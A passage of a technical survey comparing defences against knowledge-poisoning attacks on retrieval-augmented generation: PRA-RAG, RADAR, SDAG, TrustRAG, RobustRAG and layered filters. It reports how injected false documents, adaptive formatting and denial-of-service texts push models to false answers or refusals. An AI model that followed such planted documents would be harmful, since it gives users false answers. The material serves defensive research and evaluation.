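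PRA-RAG's certificate is also weaker than RobustRAG's. It limits how far the attacker can turn the averaged embedding, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. On Natural Questions with Mistral-7B, the limit averaged 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees, which leaves room for a large change in meaning.

In most of the published comparisons, PRA-RAG had the lowest ASR, but it was not always more accurate. Under PoisonedRAG:

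| Model and questions | RobustRAG accuracy | RobustRAG ASR | PRA-RAG accuracy | PRA-RAG ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 66% | 9% | 62% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 56% | 24% | 37% | 3% |
| Vicuna-7B, Natural Questions | 40% | 8% | 49% | 1% |
| Vicuna-7B, HotpotQA | 31% | 10% | 49% | 0% |

### RADAR: minimum cuts and a memory of the last answer

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, keep the isolated answers and the NLI model but replace the largest consistent set with a minimum cut. RADAR splits the documents into those it keeps and those it discards, and chooses the split with the lowest total cost:

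cost = Σ S_i (discarded documents) + Σ F_i (kept documents) + Σ M_ij (pairs split between the two)

S_i is high for a document that agrees with many others and ranks well. F_i is high for one that contradicts widely supported documents. M_ij measures how far the answers from documents i and j agree, so separating documents that agree incurs a large penalty. Standard algorithms find the best split quickly, even for large pools.

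Rank affects every document's S_i only mildly. The first of 50 documents gets less than three times the weight of the last, compared with about 175 times under ReliabilityRAG's sampling scheme.

RADAR also has a memory for questions that users ask repeatedly while the search results change. It treats its previous answer as an extra document, and updates its trust in that answer with Bayes' rule:

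new trust = πL / (πL + (1 − π)(1 − L))

where π is the earlier trust and L is the average support from the new documents. If π is 0.8 and an attack cuts the support to 0.3, trust falls only to 0.63. If support falls to 0.1 because the facts have changed, trust drops to 0.31. Storing one answer takes about a kilobyte per question, whereas an archive of old documents can take tens of megabytes. But the memory would presumably also make it harder to dislodge a false answer that got in early.

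Chen and colleagues tested this on 500 questions whose answers change over time, with 50 search results and a DeepSeek model. The baselines could also use the documents from earlier searches.

| Method | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, false document at rank 1 | ASR at rank 1 | ASR at rank 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71% | 26% | 53% | 47% |
| RobustRAG | 68% | 45% | 34% | 9% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 71% | 54% | 28% | 5% |
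| RADAR | 74% | 64% | 18% | 6% |

RADAR's lead was largest at rank 1, but RADAR was not always the most accurate method without an attack. When Chen and colleagues gave the baselines the previous answer instead of the old documents, InstructRAG reached 83%.

RobustRAG ignores the order of the documents when it combines answers, yet the ASR against it was also much higher at rank 1 than at rank 50. The attack replaces the document at the chosen rank, and the top result is most likely to contain the correct answer. Part of the harm at rank 1 therefore probably comes from losing a helpful document, which changing the weights cannot fix.

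On a fixed set of ten results from RealtimeQA, RADAR and ReliabilityRAG were both 70% accurate with a false document at rank 1, and their ASRs were 11% and 14%, respectively. The minimum cut seems to help mainly in larger or changing pools.

### Stopping documents from attending to one another

*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) presents SDAG, a method that isolates documents from one another within a single model call. Normally, when a language model processes a word in the prompt, it can use every earlier word, including those in other documents. SDAG changes the attention mask, the table that determines which words the model can use when processing each word. For a word in a document, the model can use only the instructions and earlier words in the same document. For the question and the answer, it can still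 use every document.

SDAG thus keeps the documents competing in the same context but prevents each one from changing how the model represents the others. The table gives results for Llama-8B with five documents.

| Questions | Adversarial documents | Accuracy, ordinary attention → SDAG | ASR, ordinary attention → SDAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1 | 33% → 37% | 41% → 17% |
| HotpotQA | 1 | 15% → 23% | 68% → 41% |
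| TriviaQA | 1 | 54% → 69% | 47% → 20% |
| Natural Questions | 2 | 25% → 23% | 52% → 39% |

SDAG works well against one adversarial document but much less well against two. Dekel and colleagues therefore combine it with RAGDefender, a filter that removes groups of similar documents. With three adversarial documents among ten on Natural Questions, the combination had an ASR of 14% and an accuracy of 34%, compared with 20% and 38% for RAGDefender alone.

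Dekel and colleagues argue that ordinary attention lets adversarial documents distort the model's representation of honest ones. That can't explain the benefit with one adversarial document, because they placed it last, and the model's representation of each word depends only on the text up to that point. The benefit may instead arise because the representation of the adversarial document no longer depends on the honest ones.

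SDAG lowered accuracy when there was no attack, until Dekel and colleagues briefly retrained the model to work with the new mask. Like CrAM, SDAG works only with models whose internal workings the developer controls.

### The cost of extra model calls

With ten documents, RobustRAG's keyword version and ReliabilityRAG each make ten short model calls and a final one. ReliabilityRAG also compares up to 45 pairs of answers. Its sampling version makes 21 calls and up to 190 comparisons, whatever the size of the document pool.

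The delay is smaller than you might expect from these numbers, because each call processes little text and the calls can run in parallel. Xiang and colleagues found RobustRAG 1.2 to 3.7 times as slow as an undefended system. With Mistral-7B, ReliabilityRAG raised the typical time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds for ten documents, and from 0.25 to 1.32 seconds for 50. The isolated model calls took 0.27 seconds of the added time for ten documents and 0.38 for 50, and the NLI comparisons took less than 0.05. The published breakdown doesn't account for the rest. Shen and colleagues suggest using a smaller model for the isolated answers, though it might miss subtler attacks.

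Tan and colleagues measured about 26 to 27 seconds per question for RobustRAG and 6 for PRA-RAG, while Xiang and colleagues' figures were under two seconds for short questions. The difference shows how much the hardware and implementation matter. Running calls in parallel also doesn't reduce the bill from a provider that charges by the token. The bill includes every document once in the isolated calls, each selected document again with ReliabilityRAG, and the question and instructions in every call.

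### Questions that need several documents

Answering from each document separately prevents the model from combining facts across documents, which some questions require. For the question about the cartoon character from 1934 that the University of Oregon gained permission to use, one document might describe the handshake deal and another might give the year Donald Duck was created. Neither answers the question alone, so ReliabilityRAG could drop both for yielding "I don't know". An adversarial document that states a complete false answer would then be the only one left.

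When a question needs several documents, larger groups or samples help only if the right documents are in the same one. In ReliabilityRAG's sampling version, the documents at ranks 1 and 2 appear together in at least one of the 20 samples about 31% of the time, and lower-ranked pairs do so less often. Xiang and colleagues propose splitting such a question into simpler ones and running RobustRAG on each, but they have not tested this.

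The size of the problem is unclear, because the main tests of RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG and RADAR included no dataset of questions that require combining facts from several documents. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, RobustRAG scored 57% on clean HotpotQA questions with Mistral-7B, against 55% without a defence. With Vicuna-7B it lost 11 points on HotpotQA and 19 on Natural Questions, so combining facts was apparently not the main difficulty. Many HotpotQA questions may be answerable from a single passage or from the model's memory, which would be less common with questions about a company's internal documents. SDAG is better suited to combining facts in principle, since the model can draw on every document as it writes the answer, and on HotpotQA it was more accurate than ordinary attention against a single adversarial document.

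## Testing the defences on the same questions with and without an attack

Most published figures for these defences come from their designers and usually consist of one total without the defence and one with it. These totals can hide the fact that a defence blocks the attacker's answer on some questions but causes it on others, or makes the model refuse questions it would have answered correctly. A tester has to follow each question separately to see these effects. Dahal and Xiong (2026) did this in *Prevented is Not Protected* for versions of TrustRAG and RobustRAG that they adapted to run on the same retrieved passages.

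### Four answers to every question

Dahal and Xiong record four answers to each question, from clean and from attacked retrieval, each with the defence off and on. The attacker's target, the answering model and its settings stay the same. They used PoisonedRAG passages, 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, pools of five passages and, for most tests, Llama-3-8B. With one adversarial passage per question on HotpotQA, the attacker's target appeared in this many of the 100 answers:

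| | No defence | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Clean retrieval | 17 | 29 |
| Attacked retrieval | 60 | 60 |

In the bottom row, the total is the same with TrustRAG as without it because TrustRAG prevented the target answer on 20 questions and introduced it on 20 others. The keyword version of RobustRAG prevented 15 and introduced 15. With five adversarial passages, TrustRAG prevented 65 and introduced only one, so the count fell from 96 to 32.

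The net reduction is

N = prevented − introduced = ASR without the defence − ASR with it

A paper that reports both ASRs therefore already accounts for introduced answers, even if it doesn't show them separately. The share of successful attacks prevented, here 20 out of 60, is misleading because it leaves out introduced answers.

Subtracting the clean row to isolate the effect of the attack can also mislead. The attack adds 43 target answers without a defence (60 − 17) and 31 with TrustRAG (60 − 29). It seems weaker against TrustRAG only because the target appears more often in TrustRAG's answers to clean questions. Dahal and Xiong warn against using this difference on its own.

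The rise from 17 to 29 may be due to the length of TrustRAG's answers, which had a median of about 170 words on a separate set of clean questions. If a question asks which of two films is older and the attacker's target is the newer one, a long answer will probably mention both, even if it picks the right film.

### Mentioning the attacker's answer or endorsing it

Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of answers that had changed. In 16 of the 20 preventions, the undefended answer endorsed the target and the defended one did not. Only 6 of the 20 introductions were genuine. In the other 14, the defended answer mentioned the target while questioning or rejecting the adversarial passage. String matching therefore lowers a defence's score when the defended answer explains why a document is unreliable.

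They then had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer endorsed the target, without telling it which defence had produced the answer. The table compares the two ways of scoring the same answers, with one adversarial passage per question.

| Defence | HotpotQA, target mentioned | HotpotQA, target endorsed | Natural Questions, target mentioned | Natural Questions, target endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
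| None | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 60 | 34 | 42 | 20 |
| Prompt urging caution | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |

TrustRAG looks useless on HotpotQA by the first measure but is the best of the three defences by the second. The 40 changed pairs account for a net drop of only ten endorsements (16 prevented minus 6 introduced). Most of the rest of the drop from 35 to 11 presumably comes from questions where both answers mention the target but only the undefended one endorses it.

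The prompt that urged caution about unreliable evidence made the results worse, raising endorsements from 35 to 61. Dahal and Xiong don't explain why. In Bi and colleagues' tests, a cautious prompt made most of the newer shopping agents recommend invented brands less often, so the effect may depend on the model or the wording. A developer therefore can't assume that such an instruction will do no harm.

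The judge's verdict was uncertain for 9 to 13 of the 100 answers in each of these conditions, which is too few to change the main results. Even if every uncertain TrustRAG answer on HotpotQA were an endorsement, the count would be 21, still well below 35. Dahal and Xiong also labelled 100 outputs themselves, many chosen for their difficulty, without knowing which method had produced them. The judge gave a definite verdict on 69 of the 95 outputs that had a target, and Dahal and Xiong agreed with 64 of those verdicts.

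A software error in the project shows how much the results can depend on scoring. An early version saved only the first line of each answer from the keyword method. The target appeared in 23 of the 100 truncated HotpotQA answers with one adversarial passage and in 26 with five. In the full answers, it appeared in 60 with one passage and 91 with five. The judge counted 34 and 58 endorsements, respectively.

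The small pool also disadvantages the keyword method, because one adversarial passage among only five can always put its claim on the keyword list.

It is less clear whether TrustRAG's answers were correct. On 200 clean HotpotQA questions, the judge couldn't decide whether 147 of TrustRAG's answers were right, compared with 80 of the undefended system's. Dahal and Xiong conclude that TrustRAG's effect on ordinary questions remains unresolved.

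### Detectors that catch one adversarial passage and miss five

Dahal and Xiong also tested six detectors, which inspect the pool before the model answers and make the system abstain if the pool looks suspicious. They set the thresholds on clean questions, aiming for a 1% false alarm rate. Two of the detectors measure how unevenly the passages match the question, one using the gap between retrieval scores and the other using their spread.

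On HotpotQA, each of these two caught 59 of the 60 successful attacks with one adversarial passage and none of the 96 with five. On Natural Questions, they caught 32 and 36 of the 64 with one passage and 1 of the 92 with five. The gap detector failed in the same way when Mistral-7B wrote the answers.

The AUC for these two detectors fell from 0.999 to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, probably because they had no ordinary passages for comparison. A single adversarial passage stands out because it matches the question much better than its neighbours, but on HotpotQA five adversarial passages filled every pool.

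A third detector, which treats a low minimum score as suspicious, had an AUC of 0.000 with five passages. The attacked pools had consistently higher minimum scores than the clean ones, so the opposite rule would have separated them almost perfectly. Dahal and Xiong had fixed the direction beforehand and didn't reverse it, because reversing it would have tuned the detector to the attack.

TrustRAG's clustering has the opposite weakness, since it misses single adversarial documents. A developer who tested either method without varying the number of adversarial documents could badly misjudge it.

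An interception also leaves the user without an answer. The detectors use only the pool, so they would probably have made the system abstain on many attacked questions that it had answered correctly.

### False answers that need a genuine passage

Dilution relies on genuine passages making the correct answer more likely. Dahal and Xiong looked for an exception they call split knowledge, in which the model reaches the false answer only by combining an injected passage with a genuine one. For example, a user might ask where the director of a film was born. A genuine passage names the director, and an injected passage gives that person a false birthplace without mentioning the film.

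They prepared 311 HotpotQA questions of this kind. When the target appeared in the answer, they generated the answer again without the genuine passage, without the injected passage, and without either. A case is strict if the target appears only when both passages are present.

| Retriever and model | Answers containing the target | Injected passage alone was enough | Strict cases |
|---|---|---|---|
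| Contriever, Llama-3-8B | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| BGE, Llama-3-8B | 18 | 12 | 2 |
| Contriever, Llama-3.1-70B | 18 | 14 | 0 |

Even the best result, 7 in 311, is a success rate of about 2%. This is partly because both passages reached the pool for only 149 questions in that setup, but the rate on those questions is still under 5%. An ordinary PoisonedRAG passage put the target into 60% of answers with the same retriever and model, and in 57 of those 60 cases the adversarial passage was enough by itself.

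Correct documents therefore don't always dilute an attack. In the invented example, the passage that names the director is true and relevant, but extra copies of it would only make the false conclusion easier to reach. To dilute a split-knowledge attack, a defender would need documents that contradict the injected claim, such as one that gives the real birthplace. The low success rates suggest that these attacks are a minor exception for now, at least for the models tested.

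The keyword version of RobustRAG stopped six of the seven strict cases, as one would expect from a method that answers from each passage separately. TrustRAG also stopped six, but it introduced the target into 20 other answers, so the number of answers containing the target rose from 27 to 37. These counts use string matching, so they may again include answers that reject the claim.

### Seven defences against thirteen attacks

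RAG Security Bench is a broader comparison, but it lacks matched records for each question. Zhang and colleagues ran thirteen attacks against seven defences in 2025, with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model. Seven of the attacks aim for a particular false answer, and two of those seven use injected instructions. The table averages results over those seven attacks.

| Defence | Natural Questions, ASR | Natural Questions, accuracy | HotpotQA, ASR | HotpotQA, accuracy |
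|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 14% | 91% | 6% |
| Paraphrasing the question | 79% | 12% | 90% | 7% |
| Removing text with high perplexity | 78% | 14% | 90% | 8% |
| Removing unusually long embedding vectors | 78% | 14% | 92% | 6% |
| AstuteRAG | 52% | 40% | 75% | 24% |
| InstructRAG | 50% | 45% | 62% | 25% |
| RobustRAG | 27% | 43% | 36% | 37% |
| TrustRAG | 4% | 71% | 7% | 59% |

Paraphrasing and the two simple filters gave almost no protection. AstuteRAG and InstructRAG, which prompt the model to weigh the documents against its own knowledge, gave moderate protection against false answers. They did much better against three denial-of-service attacks on Natural Questions, cutting the average ASR from 77% to 3% and 2% respectively. This may be because a document that only provokes a refusal offers no rival answer to compete with the model's own knowledge.

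RobustRAG did especially well against CorruptRAG, the attack that dismisses the correct answer as outdated. On Natural Questions, it cut the success rates of the two CorruptRAG variants from 89% and 88% to 25% and 26%, while the rate for PoisonedRAG's black-box version fell only from 62% to 31%. This is probably because the model fell back on its own knowledge when it wrote the final answer from a list of keywords. Isolated answering, which should help most against documents that discredit others, is a less likely explanation, because CorruptRAG's texts held about nine places in ten and left few honest passages to outvote them. On MS MARCO, however, one CorruptRAG variant still succeeded 55% of the time.

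TrustRAG had by far the lowest ASR and the highest accuracy under attack, but it had a considerable drawback. Zhang and colleagues found in its logs that its first stage often removed all five retrieved texts, even when all were benign. With no attack and no defence, the system answered 82% of these Natural Questions targets and 92% of the HotpotQA targets correctly. With TrustRAG, accuracy on HotpotQA stayed between 54% and 63% under all thirteen attacks, which is consistent with the logs and suggests that the retrieved documents had little effect on the answers.

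Zhang and colleagues didn't run the defences on clean retrieval, but one of their attacks provides a rough substitute. Phantom, a denial-of-service attack, got almost none of its texts into the pool under the benchmark's default settings. Accuracy in that test was:

| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 97% |
| InstructRAG | 98% | 86% |
| AstuteRAG | 95% | 93% |
| RobustRAG | 84% | 85% |
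| TrustRAG | 82% | 59% |

Zhang and colleagues left out every question to which the undefended system had replied "I don't know". This raises the accuracy in the first row and so exaggerates these losses somewhat, but it can hardly explain a drop from 97% to 59%. The TrustRAG paper, by contrast, reported that its defence raised clean accuracy on Natural Questions from 71% to 82%. The tests used a weaker model that often failed with ordinary retrieval, which left much more room for improvement.

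### Layered defences against an adaptive attacker

None of these attackers changed tactics in response to the defence. Several studies from 2026 include an attacker who does, and some of these studies test several defences in layers, on the theory that a document has to get past every layer.

In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a defence with three layers and then attacked it. The first layer screens each document for signs of tampering. The second ranks the remaining documents by a trust score, based on their source labels, their overlap with one another and their relevance. In the third, three language models from different companies all read the surviving documents and vote. The adaptive attack changed only the formatting of the false passages, to remove the one feature that the screen was actually detecting.

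| Questions | Attacker | ASR, no defence | ASR, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Unaware of the defence | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | Adaptive | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | Unaware of the defence | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA | Adaptive | 86% | 85% |

All 500 adaptive documents per dataset passed the screen. Without the defence, the change reduced the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 79% to 56%. But the defence no longer helped, and on Natural Questions it made things slightly worse.

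The second and third layers failed together because both depend on the whole pool. Documents written to support the same false claim share much of their wording, so they get high overlap scores. Adversarial documents overtook benign ones on overlap when they made up 21% of the pool on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO. Mohanty and colleagues had expected this to happen only at 50%. When the three models disagreed, the system discarded the least trusted documents and searched again, and by then those were often the benign ones.

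To examine these two layers alone, Mohanty and colleagues fixed the number of adversarial documents in pools of five:

| Adversarial documents | ASR | Average agreement among the three models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The models agreed most when they were nearly always wrong. Using models from three companies doesn't make their errors independent if all three read the same false documents. The experiment doesn't have figures for each row without the defences, so the defence layers may still have helped when there were only one or two adversarial documents. But the software labelled every injected document as untrusted, an advantage that a real system wouldn't have.

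*GuardRAG*, a filter that removes the most suspicious tight group of documents from the pool, lost less of its protection. On HotpotQA, an attacker who could see the filter's reactions succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% without the defence, and accuracy was 64%. A simpler attack that tried to make the documents less alike succeeded 6% of the time. GuardRAG's results also support the worry that clustering filters can undo dilution. When the correct passages in a clean pool were paraphrases of one another, the filter removed 36% of the benign passages and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%.

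*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) combined keyword and dense retrieval, a reranker, and a vote among isolated answers. With one adversarial document per question, this combination reduced judged attack success from 57.5% to 25.6% at six times the running time, or to 21.3% at eleven times. The reranker alone reduced it to 46.8%, but an attacker who optimised against that reranker raised it to 51.2%. The isolated vote alone reduced it to 38.2% with five passages and 31.4% with ten, but Qian didn't test an attacker who adapted to the vote.

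A single document could still win some of these votes, presumably because so few retrieved passages contain the answer. Even so, Mohanty and colleagues now consider isolated answering better founded than their own panel. *RAGuard*, another layered defence, offers at most partial protection against attackers who use the retriever's parameters to optimise documents, and its evaluation doesn't cover such attacks.

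### What a fair test should report

A fair test should run every question under the four matched conditions and report accuracy and ASR for each. Mohanty et al. and Qian report ASR without accuracy, so their results don't show whether blocked attacks led to correct answers. Researchers should also state whether they count a mention of the target as a success, and preferably publish the answers so others can rescore them.

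Abstentions should be reported separately from ASR, because refusals raise the ASR in a denial-of-service test but lower it in a test of false answers. In the Phantom denial-of-service test on Natural Questions, refusals gave RobustRAG an ASR of 14% although almost no adversarial text had reached the pool.

Accuracy without an attack has to be measured with the defence switched on. Zhang and colleagues instead compare TrustRAG under attack with an undefended system that is not under attack, so the difference in accuracy combines the damage done by the attack with the damage done by the defence.

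The adversarial share of the pool matters as much as the number of documents injected, and a test should measure it before and after any filtering. The test should cover at least one pool with a single adversarial document and one where adversarial documents form the majority, since the gap detector fails at one of these extremes and TrustRAG's clustering at the other. It should also include at least one attacker who knows the defence.

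Tests should also use more questions than usual. With 100 matched questions, TrustRAG's net reduction on HotpotQA is zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −12 to +13 percentage points, so the defence could be either useful or harmful.
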